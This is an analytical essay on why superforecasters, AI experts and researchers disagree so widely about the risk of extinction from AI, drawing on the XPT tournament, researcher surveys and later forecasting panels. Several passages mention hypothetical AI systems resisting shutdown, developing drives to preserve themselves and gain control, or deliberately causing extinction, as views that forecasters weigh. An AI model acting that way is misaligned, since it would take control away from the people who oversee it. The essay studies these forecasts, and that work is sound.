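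Narayanan and Kapoor take this further with a thought experiment. Two forecasters answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability. One always reports it, but the other never reports less than 1%, so she overstates every risk smaller than that. They ask how many forecasts it would take to be 95% sure that the better forecaster ends up with the better score.

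The two differ only on questions with a true probability below the 1% floor, ε, and these are a fraction ε of the total. On those questions, their scores differ by about ε on average under the logarithmic rule, which penalises a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, and by about ε² under the Brier rule. Across all questions, the average difference is therefore about ε² under the logarithmic rule and ε³ under the Brier rule. The random error in an average of *N* scores shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*N*, so it takes roughly 1/ε⁴ or 1/ε⁶ questions to detect the difference. With ε at 0.01, that is a hundred million questions under the logarithmic rule and a trillion under the Brier rule.

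These figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and one may get an easier set. If both answered the same questions, their luck on ordinary ones would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. That is still far too many to ask in practice. The XPT had 172, counting each date separately.

Small probabilities are also difficult to express as a single number. If the Samotsvety forecaster who wavered between 0.2% and 20% on AI finds the two ends equally plausible, she might give the ordinary average, which is 10.1%, or the middle on a logarithmic scale, which is 2%. Scoring rules favour the ordinary average, and since the high end dominates it, Narayanan and Kapoor expect forecasters who are very unsure to give high answers. This probably did not affect the XPT much, because nobody was going to score its forecasts for 2100.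 But two people with exactly the same doubts could still differ by a factor of five because they summarise them differently, and the wider their doubts, the larger the factor. It would usually be larger for AI than for nuclear war if people are more unsure about AI.

### Asking the same people twice

The public survey that FRI ran alongside the XPT provides evidence that people struggle with these numbers. Karger describes the experiment in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. FRI recruited several hundred people through Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies, and asked them for the chance of various disasters by 2100. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI, not far from the superforecasters' and experts' estimates.

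FRI then went back to the same people and showed them eight or ten examples of unlikely events with their true probabilities. It also had them answer in odds ("1 in *x*") this time.

| Extinction by 2100 | First answer | With examples of rare events | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

(People sometimes quote 1 in 30 million as the figure for extinction from any cause, but Karger gives it for AI.)

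It isn't clear what caused the drop, because FRI changed the format and added the examples at the same time. People asked for a percentage tend to answer between 1 and 99, whereas they mostly see odds used for rare events such as lottery wins and lightning strikes. But the examples may have mattered more than the format. When FRI removed the least likely ones in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may have been badly confused about probability, or they may only have meant that AI extinction was as unlikely as anything listed. Either way, their answers depended more on FRI's list than on their beliefs about AI.

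Examples can also push an estimate up. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American's death would be caused by a bee or wasp sting. She said less than one in a million. He told her that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, and she changed her answer to one in 70,000. The right answer was about one in 50,000, so after one comparison she went from at least 20 times too low to nearly correct. This is only one person's guess, and Karger didn't claim to know whether examples help on average. He said early results from another experiment, with a few hundred people, suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate estimates of small probabilities than others.

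As of Karger's interview in September 2024, FRI hadn't tried this wording on superforecasters or experts. An FRI employee, commenting on FRI's announcement of the XPT, expected it to have a smaller effect on them, because the experts mostly had settled views already and superforecasters are used to thinking about probabilities. Another commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If the wording moved superforecasters by three orders of magnitude instead of six, their 0.38% estimate for AI extinction would fall to about one in 260,000.

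This would cast doubt on the level of everyone's estimates, but it wouldn't necessarily explain the disagreement. If a change of wording divided every answer by a thousand, the ratios between the forecasters' answers would stay the same. Wording can add to the spread only if it affects people differently, for instance because some look for a suitable percentage while others think in terms of lottery odds. That could well have happened in the XPT, where a few people wrote one in a trillion and others never seem to have considered anything below 0.1%.

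The table also gives no sign that estimates of AI risk are especially sensitive to wording. The estimate for extinction from any cause fell slightly more than the one for AI. Respondents may have had AI in mind for both, but as far as this experiment shows, the difficulty is in estimating extinction risk in general.

### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

FRI used reciprocal scoring for the XPT's distant dates. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explains why this method could reward good forecasting of the event itself.

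Suppose an organiser randomly divides excellent forecasters into two teams and asks them for the chance of an engineered pandemic in the next 25 years. Each team also predicts the other team's median forecast. The organiser can then compare these predictions with the actual medians and pay the forecasters who came closest within days, instead of waiting 25 years.

Imagine you are on one of the teams. You can't see what the other team is doing, but you know that its members are careful, have the same evidence and want to predict your team's answer. Your best plan is to work out what the evidence supports and assume that they will do the same. Game theorists call this plan an *equilibrium* because nobody can earn more by departing from it while everyone else follows it.

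There are other equilibria. If forecasters all expect each other to say 1% because it is a round number, each does best by saying 1%, and no one has to study pandemics. The organiser therefore needs rules that prevent collusion and make lazy guesses likely to score poorly. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call scores like these a silver standard and actual outcomes the gold standard. They recommend treating the scores with caution until they prove useful, for instance by predicting things that people can later check.

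Researchers have used the method to forecast the effects of Covid-19 policies, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the forecasts were as good as those from ordinary scoring. But they doubt it would work for AI extinction, because it relies on forecasters getting closer to the truth when they work harder. Covid forecasters had data to study. But if there is little useful evidence about AI extinction, extra work won't bring two teams' forecasts closer together, and they will have to guess at each other's opinions.

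Publishing the XPT's results may have made this worse. Anyone who enters a similar tournament can now look up the old medians and expect other participants to stay near them. This alone could bring estimates closer together over the next few years, so someone who sees a narrower spread in a later tournament should first check whether the organisers paid people to predict one another's forecasts.

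The Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of both catastrophe and extinction, for every source of risk. If this skill reflects good judgement, the lower estimates deserve more weight, but these participants may simply have thought like the people they were predicting. A forecaster who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 0.4% and assumes that other people think as she does will predict the superforecasters' median of 0.38% almost perfectly. Another who puts it at 10% and makes the same assumption will be far off, even if 10% is the better estimate.

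The pattern is also weak evidence about AI in particular, because the good predictors were less worried about pathogens and nuclear war too. They probably differed from the others in a general habit of giving lower numbers, or in their general outlook.

### An AI question on which the groups agreed

FRI has since found a question about AI risk on which experts and generalists apparently agree. If the risk were simply impossible to quantify, they should disagree whatever the question. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, FRI asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. It also asked how the risk would change if *large language models* (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) passed certain tests, and if governments and companies took certain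 precautions.

| Situation | Experts' median for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No special assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

FRI's summary gives separate figures only for the experts and describes the generalists' results as "similar". The two groups' medians could still differ by perhaps a factor of two, and individual forecasts can vary widely even when medians agree. But "similar" would not describe the XPT's results on AI extinction by 2030, where the experts' median was 200 times the superforecasters'.

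Although these forecasters agreed with each other, most were wrong about AI. They expected it to match the virologists only after 2030, but by April 2025 FRI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model already could. To be consistent with their own answers, the experts should then have raised their estimate for 2028 from 0.3% towards 1.5%.

Forecasters can disagree about AI even when the question is near-term and concrete. They disagree about extinction by 2030, which is near-term. Samotsvety's question about AI killing over a million people in a single year was also near-term and fairly concrete, yet the highest answer was 40 times the lowest.

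A more likely reason is that, in the biological question, people would cause the epidemic and AI would only make it easier. The participants had to consider who might want to do this, how much laboratory skill it would take and how far AI would reduce the skill required. Biologists know a lot about such things, and a generalist can learn enough from them to make a similar estimate. The participants didn't have to judge what goals an AI would have or whether it would resist being shut down.

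The adversarial collaboration supports the same conclusion. Its groups differed 17-fold on the risk of people deliberately using AI to cause extinction, and 600-fold on the risk of an AI doing so on purpose. Both questions are about extinction by 2100, neither has a precedent, and both require the sceptics to give very small probabilities. Difficulty with small numbers may well explain much of the 17-fold gap, but it can't explain why the gap grows to 600-fold when forecasters have to judge how an AI would behave on its own.

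## Testing for differences in knowledge and outlook

Forecasters disagree most when judging how an AI would behave on its own, and some have studied that subject far more than others. If differences in knowledge explain the disagreement, forecasters with the same expertise should give similar estimates, and non-experts should move towards the experts' estimates after hearing what the experts know.

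### Disagreement among AI researchers

Estimates from the XPT's AI experts were spread fairly evenly from 1 in 1,000 to near certainty, apart from two very low answers, so the middle half covers about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 32.

Only 29 people gave those answers, but a much larger survey shows almost the same spread. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. It collected its latest results in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It invited people who had published in 2023 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, it sent 19,874 invitations and about 10% of recipients replied.

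Survey respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This question is broader than the XPT's because it has no deadline and includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The commentator Richard Hanania gives the quartiles as 1% and 25%, so the middle half of the answers spans a factor of 25, or 1.4 orders of magnitude.

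The median rose from 5% in the 2023 survey to 10% in the 2024 survey, but researchers probably didn't become twice as worried in a year. People tend to answer this kind of question in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them say 10% or more, and in 2024, 51% did. The mean, which doesn't jump in this way, rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

Only 10% of the invited researchers replied, and they may not be typical. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the 2023 survey and declined to answer because he thought many of its questions took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". If enough sceptics did the same, the median is too high. Portfolio adds that the survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies,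 which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew on. In principle, the share of all invited researchers who would say 10% or more could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. But self-selection is a poor explanation for the spread of answers, because a survey that attracted only worried people would probably show less disagreement than exists in the field.

Knowing how to build AI may not help much in forecasting what it will do. In the same survey, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was instead about when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the second date should be no later than the first. AI Impacts isn't sure why the two are 56 years apart.

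Researchers also disagree about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report, describes an online survey of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews conducted in October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said that AGI already existed, while 52% said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The survey was small, but the researchers disagreed even though they had all seen the same products.

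Experts also disagree about which harms from AI matter most. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three risks out of 24 that worried them most for the years to 2030. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by 26.8% of them, compared with the 12.5% expected if they had picked at random. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a University College London team asked over 4,000 AI researchers about their worries and got answers very different from the warnings in the headlines. Portfolio says that 3% of respondents in a survey of that size named existential risk as their main concern. This is consistent with the 10% median, since a researcher can think extinction fairly likely and still worry more about disinformation, which is happening now.

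### Familiarity with the case for concern

Perhaps the relevant knowledge is familiarity with the arguments about AI safety, which many AI researchers have never studied. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this with a survey of 111 people who had trained or worked in machine learning. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at the NeurIPS conference, along with about 100 PhD students and some of his professional contacts. He also included AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship programme under which he ran the survey.

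Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". They also said how far they agreed with nine statements about AI and its risks. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, one of the AI safety ideas, or had only heard the name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract wrongly says that only 21% had heard of it.) Much of the concerned group's case in the adversarial collaboration rested on this idea.

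The people who knew least about the safety ideas were the least concerned. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from rejecting it.

That conclusion is too strong for the data. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. Concern could also lead to familiarity, since people who are worried about AI are probably more likely to read about AI safety than people who think the worry is silly. A person's job could explain both familiarity and concern, because safety researchers have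 to know these terms and most of them chose the work because they were concerned.

A few safety researchers could account for this correlation. The average answers that Field gives for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that he surveyed seven of them. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement, they averaged 1.57 for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. If those seven also rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence 2.5 points higher than everyone else did, they alone would produce a correlation of roughly −0.2, even if knowledge made no difference to the others' answers about risk.

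The concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with the ideas from ordinary machine learning, so it isn't clear that either side knows more overall. An engineer might say that safety researchers worry because they don't understand how these systems work. Field's data would support that about as well as the opposite complaint, that engineers don't worry because they don't understand the safety arguments.

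### What happens when people share information

A better test is to give people information and see whether they change their minds. Field tried this by randomly assigning respondents one of four short texts to read. Three were warnings: an excerpt on alignment by the AI textbook author Stuart Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy on the dangers of new technologies, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about preventing the misuse of AI that didn't mention extinction.

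Respondents were assigned texts at random, which avoids the problem of worried people choosing to read more. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The test was weak because only 87 people got far enough to answer the questions again, about 22 for each text, and they had spent less than five minutes reading.

The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had far longer to consider the other side's case and understood it, yet their median estimate barely changed. Ignorance of the arguments therefore can't explain their low estimates, though it may well explain some of those from researchers who have never come across the arguments.

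Large language models are an unusual comparison because they have all learned from much of the same text. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put AI Impacts' question to 241 models from 33 developers. The median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a factor of 4.5. The researchers' answers varied much more, with even the middle half spanning a factor of 25.

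The models' agreement doesn't show that people would agree if they had all read the same things. Kauk warns that the models' answers aren't independent judgements. They probably echo published surveys of experts, and the companies that train the models also influence how they answer. Kauk also averaged five answers from each model, which removes some of the variation. Reading the same arguments can bring people's estimates together whether or not the arguments are good.

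Some of the most relevant information isn't public. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a report by METR, four of whose researchers spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors. A sceptic complained that too much was missing, and Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is very worried, agreed that the debate needed far more concrete evidence. Secrets like these probably explain little of the disagreement in 2022, when forecasters relied mostly on public information, but they could help sustain disagreement now. Mother Jones also reports that some former sceptics have partly changed their minds.

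### Who took part

If knowledge doesn't explain much, the XPT's groups may have differed because different kinds of people joined them. FRI's main report on the tournament classifies 32 of the 80 experts as specialists in AI, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and nine in climate, and the other 15 as general experts on long-run risks. It reports that 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

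About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had been to an effective altruism meetup. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good, and many of its members think preventing an AI catastrophe is one of them. The difference suggests that many experts had friends or colleagues who already took AI extinction risk seriously, although going to one meetup doesn't make someone a member. FRI acknowledges that its experts may not be representative of their fields.

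The Unjournal commissions public reviews of research, including two outside reviews of the tournament report, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2*. It later had the AI model Claude compare the report with its journal version. According to Claude, the journal version left out several of the reviewers' main suggestions, including more statistical measures and inference. Those would be useful here because many of the comparisons between groups depend on a few dozen people or fewer.

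A median can change greatly depending on who is surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of people who attended an event on the subject at Harvard University. They answered a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' question, choosing from ranges rather than writing a number.

| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
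| XPT AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment | 5% |
| Published AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment | 10% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Extinction or disempowerment | 40% to 60% |

People who attend an event about AI extinction are probably more worried about it than most, which seems the most likely reason for the result in the bottom row.

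Effective altruism is a weaker explanation for the gap between the XPT's two groups. AI Impacts invited researchers because they had published papers, whatever their views on risk, and their median risk estimate was higher than that of the XPT's AI experts. Some of that difference must come from AI Impacts asking about a broader outcome with no deadline, and self-selection may also have contributed. Even so, FRI could probably have found AI researchers who were more worried than the superforecasters without recruiting from effective altruism.

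Effective altruism also can't explain why superforecasters disagree so much with one another. Only about eight of the 89 had been to an effective altruism meetup. If exposure to the movement were the main reason estimates differed, the rest might have agreed closely, but the superforecasters' estimates for AI varied as much as the AI experts' did.

Experts who join a forecasting tournament may also be unusual in ways unrelated to any movement. Superforecasters regularly enter such tournaments, but most experts would find it strange to spend four months on one. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One reader of the results suggested that the experts who joined might be unusually open to unconventional ideas, and so more willing to believe that AI could kill everyone. Giving participants a personality questionnaire would be an easy way to test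 this.

### Worry about other risks

XPT participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pathogens. Knowing a lot about AI is no reason to think a pandemic more likely, so this pattern suggests that participants differed in their general outlook. Some may see civilisation as fragile, or be more willing to believe in disasters that have never happened. Others may just be reluctant to give very low probabilities.

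The group medians roughly show how much this matters. For nuclear extinction by 2100, the median forecast among experts in other fields, many of them AI specialists, was 2.6 times the superforecasters' median. These experts had no special knowledge of nuclear war, so 2.6 is a reasonable guess at how many times more worried the experts were in general. The nuclear specialists' median was nearly three times that of the other experts.

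If the same general worry accounts for a factor of 2.6 in the 7.9-fold gap on AI extinction, a factor of about three remains, roughly the same as for the nuclear specialists. On a logarithmic scale, general worry would then account for a little under half of the gap, and the rest would come from whatever makes specialists more worried about their own subject. They could be more worried because of what they know, or because people who fear a particular disaster choose to study it.

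Both groups' median forecasts made extinction by AI about five times as likely as extinction by nuclear war (5.1 times for the superforecasters, 5.5 times for the specialists in each risk). The specialists' medians were therefore higher than the superforecasters' by about the same factor for both risks, which produces a larger gap in percentage points for the larger risk. So the medians are further apart on AI mostly because both groups think AI is more dangerous.

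A general outlook explains the spread between individuals less well. If it multiplied all of a person's estimates by the same amount, it would widen the spread equally for every risk, but individual estimates vary far more for AI than for nuclear war. To explain that difference, outlook would have to affect AI estimates more strongly than nuclear ones.

Field's survey found that respondents' opinions on separate questions about AI formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool. They tended to agree that future AIs won't have goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Others saw future AI as an agent, more like a new species than a piece of software, and expected it to develop drives to preserve itself and gain control.

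Someone who thinks of AI as a tool will therefore tend to give a low probability at every step towards extinction, and modest differences in the same direction at each step multiply into a very large difference in the final estimate. Estimates for nuclear war can diverge less in this way because people already agree about what the weapons do. Field didn't ask about nuclear war, so he can't show that opinions about it are less tightly linked. But his clusters fit the XPT's long tail of very low AI estimates better than a general tendency to worry does.

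### Why months of argument changed so little

Outlook might explain why forecasters start far apart, but they could still change their forecasts when they meet someone who disagrees. Even a little deference would have been visible in the XPT. If each group had given the other's median a tenth of the weight, on a logarithmic scale, the experts' median would have fallen from 3% to 2.4% and the superforecasters' would have risen from 0.38% to 0.47%, cutting the ratio between them from 7.9 to 5.2.

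Some participants blamed the way FRI ran the tournament. By the time the superforecasters and experts met, many were tired of it after months of work, and FRI no longer required them to post on the forum. They argued in written comments, and one participant thought calls would have worked better. Another wondered whether putting people in teams had made them more stubborn. These problems probably did some harm, but the adversarial collaboration used video calls and much longer discussions about AI alone, and its two sides hardly converged either.

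Karger and colleagues suggest a psychological reason in their 2025 paper. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already think, whereas ideal reasoners would search carefully for clues about the distant future and change their estimates when they found some. Karger and colleagues argue that people do this more when they are less at risk of embarrassment, and nobody can prove a forecast for 2100 wrong for a very long time.

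They offer two pieces of evidence. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, where events could soon prove them wrong. This group also overestimated how worried other participants were about AI in the long run.

Another possibility is that both sides had already weighed the arguments. Someone who already knows the other side's case, and knows that they believe it, learns nothing from hearing it again. This would explain well why many of the experts didn't change their minds, since nearly half had spent hundreds of hours on existential risk in the previous year. It would be a weaker explanation for the superforecasters, most of whom hadn't spent that much time on the subject.

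The difference between short-range and long-range forecasts doesn't help much in choosing between these explanations. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only in 2050 should make ordinary forecasts for 2030 and alarming ones for 2100, even if she has looked at the evidence honestly. The short-range forecasts also weren't moderate on every measure. The ratio of the AI experts' median forecast for extinction to the superforecasters' was far bigger for 2030 than for 2100, although both medians for 2030 were so small that neither group risked embarrassment.

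The mistakes about other people's views are more useful evidence. If the most worried participants had taken account of what everyone else thought, they should have known roughly what the others would forecast. They expected more agreement than there was, so learning the actual forecasts should have lowered their own estimates at least slightly. But people often assume that others think as they do, and they can make that mistake without searching for evidence that confirms their own view.

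A better test would follow the same people over time. If worried forecasters lower their estimates for a particular year as that year approaches, even when nothing has happened to make the danger look smaller, fear of embarrassment is a likely reason. That explanation is unlikely if they change their estimates only in response to events.

The same psychology should apply to sceptics. Someone who gives a one-in-a-million chance of extinction by 2100 is as safe from embarrassment as someone who gives 50%, and probably safer. Each year that humanity survives will feel to the sceptic like confirmation, even though a forecaster who gives 3% also expects survival. A sceptic can also dismiss each new advance in AI as not the dangerous kind, just as a worried person can treat it as a warning.

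Karger and colleagues give evidence about the most worried participants, but not about those whose extremely low estimates widen the spread for AI on a logarithmic scale. To test whether the participants with low estimates also search for confirmation, one would have to check whether they underestimate how worried others are, and whether they are more extreme about 2100 than about questions that will soon have answers.

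## Checking the forecasters against events since 2022

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, but the XPT also had questions with much earlier dates. By mid-2025, FRI knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions, which covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and biological and nuclear weapons. If one side in the extinction debate had done much better on these 38, people would have some reason to trust its extinction forecasts more.

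### Forecasts of AI progress

Both groups underestimated AI progress. For four questions, the Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group had given to the outcome. For the three questions about test scores, this is presumably the probability of a score at least as high as the actual one.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (problems from mathematics contests) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
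| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams, up to postgraduate level) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The olympiad was the biggest surprise. The experts' median date of 2030 was five years too late, and the superforecasters' 2035 was ten.

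Participants in the XPT had some warning that forecasts of AI progress could be too low. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reviews an earlier set of forecasts for MATH and MMLU. When its author first checked them, in mid-2022, the actual scores were far above what most of those forecasters had thought likely. The XPT began at about that time, and its participants still guessed too low.

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions. If the questions were unrelated, the results would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters' (the product of the ratios in the last column). But one improvement in language models can raise all three test scores and help with the olympiad, so the four results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The ratio for any single question is below 4. The experts didn't do well either.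 If these percentages are chances of a result at least that good, a well-calibrated group's percentages should average about 50% over many questions, and the experts' averaged half that.

### Energy, weapons and disease

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, whereas the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

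The experts expected more change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. Perhaps specialists tend to expect a lot to happen in their own subject. If so, their forecasts will do well whenever that subject changes quickly, and their better results on AI are weak evidence that they are also right about the risk of catastrophe.

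Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. By FRI's measure, only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group of participants from the least accurate, roughly the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or around the 3rd percentile.

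Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it beat only the no-change rule, and FRI calls the evidence for that weak. The rules did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen.

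The unlikely events may also help explain why the groups' scores were so similar. Suppose one forecaster gives a biological attack a 1% chance and another gives it 0.01%. If no attack occurs, that outcome was only 1.01 times as likely under the second forecast as under the first. It would take nearly 80 such non-events to favour the second forecaster as strongly as the QuALITY result alone favours the experts.

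There is less to report on pandemics. Williams expected two disease questions to resolve in 2024, one about malaria deaths and one about uptake of mRNA vaccines against diseases not caused by coronaviruses, but FRI's summary of the results mentions neither. Their results would not have been very informative about extinction anyway. Malaria kills large numbers of people every year, so a forecaster could predict the deaths perfectly by extending the trend, without knowing anything about engineered viruses.

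Forecasts about AI have faced a harder test since 2022 than forecasts about pandemics or nuclear war. The two groups may agree more closely on nuclear catastrophe and natural pathogens because they understand those risks better, but they could also be making the same mistake, and no event since 2022 would have revealed it.

### Whether accurate forecasters were more worried

FRI also divided the participants into quarters by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the estimates were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the most accurate forecasters so far don't favour either side.

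The test could have missed a weak correlation, because with about 160 participants only correlations of around 0.15 or more stand out from chance. Luck also affects scores on a few dozen questions, which tends to hide a real correlation. Someone who foresaw the progress in AI could have lost that advantage by being too optimistic about hydrogen. A score based only on the AI questions would be more relevant, but with four closely related questions it would be hard to tell skill from a general belief that AI improves quickly.

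Still, the result weakens one argument for the lower estimates, which is that they tended to come from the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts. So far, the participants who best predicted events have not tended to give lower estimates.

More of the XPT's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has long written about the dangers of AI, will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A "yes" would be nine times as likely under the experts' forecast as under the superforecasters'. A "no" would be only 1.09 times as likely under the superforecasters' forecast, so it would give us very little evidence about which group to trust.

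### What faster progress changes

For AI to cause extinction by 2100, someone has to build a sufficiently powerful system, and that system then has to kill everyone. The olympiad result is evidence about how soon such a system might be built, but it is little evidence about whether the system would kill everyone, because a system that can solve hard mathematics problems may or may not have goals that conflict with human survival.

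In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics and the concerned group both put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%, so this was not their main disagreement. If a sceptic became certain that powerful AI would arrive by then and changed nothing else, her estimate of the risk would rise by only about a ninth.

The expected date of AGI matters much more for short-range forecasts. The XPT experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters'. If the superforecasters had raised their probability of AGI by 2030 from 1% to the experts' 9%, and raised their extinction estimate in proportion, the ratio would have fallen to about 22.

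Fast progress could also make AI more dangerous by leaving people less time to learn how to control it. FRI asked about this in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP as a monthly survey of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, designed to collect precise forecasts that events can prove wrong. For example, the median forecast for AI's share of US electricity use in 2030 was 7%. Arvind Narayanan co-wrote the paper despite his doubts about extinction estimates.

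The ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and did ask about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines an AI catastrophe almost as the XPT does. AI must be the direct cause, and the threshold is the death of more than 10% of humanity rather than at least 10%. Respondents considered a slow scenario for 2030, in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table shows the experts' median forecasts. Those that assume neither scenario come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

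| Assumption about AI in 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The forecast risk is five times higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one for the two later dates, and more than twelve times higher for 2030. In their written comments, optimists and pessimists agreed that this was because governments and society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first, as the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had.

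So speed does affect the risk, but it explains little of the gap in the XPT. Imagine that both XPT groups had accepted the LEAP experts' figures for 2100, 10% after rapid progress and 2% after slow progress, and that each had given rapid progress the same probability as it gave to Bostrom affirming AGI. The superforecasters' estimate would have been

0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 2% = 2.08%,

and the experts' would have been

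0.09 × 10% + 0.91 × 2% = 2.72%.

The first figure is very close to the superforecasters' actual median for AI catastrophe, 2.13%, but the second is far from the experts' 12%. The calculation is crude, because it ignores everything between the two scenarios and uses Bostrom's opinion as a rough substitute for the rapid one. Even so, the experts must have disagreed with the superforecasters about much more than what would happen by 2030.

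### Estimates made in 2026

The LEAP experts' median of 5% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 falls between the XPT superforecasters' 2.13% and the XPT experts' 12%, for nearly the same outcome. LEAP surveyed different experts and chose a broader panel than the XPT's, which could by itself account for the lower median. The lower figure therefore doesn't establish that experts have become less worried or that the two sides are converging. FRI's summary also reports only medians for catastrophe, which don't show how much the experts disagree, since a panel with a median of 5% might contain people at one in a million and people at 90%.

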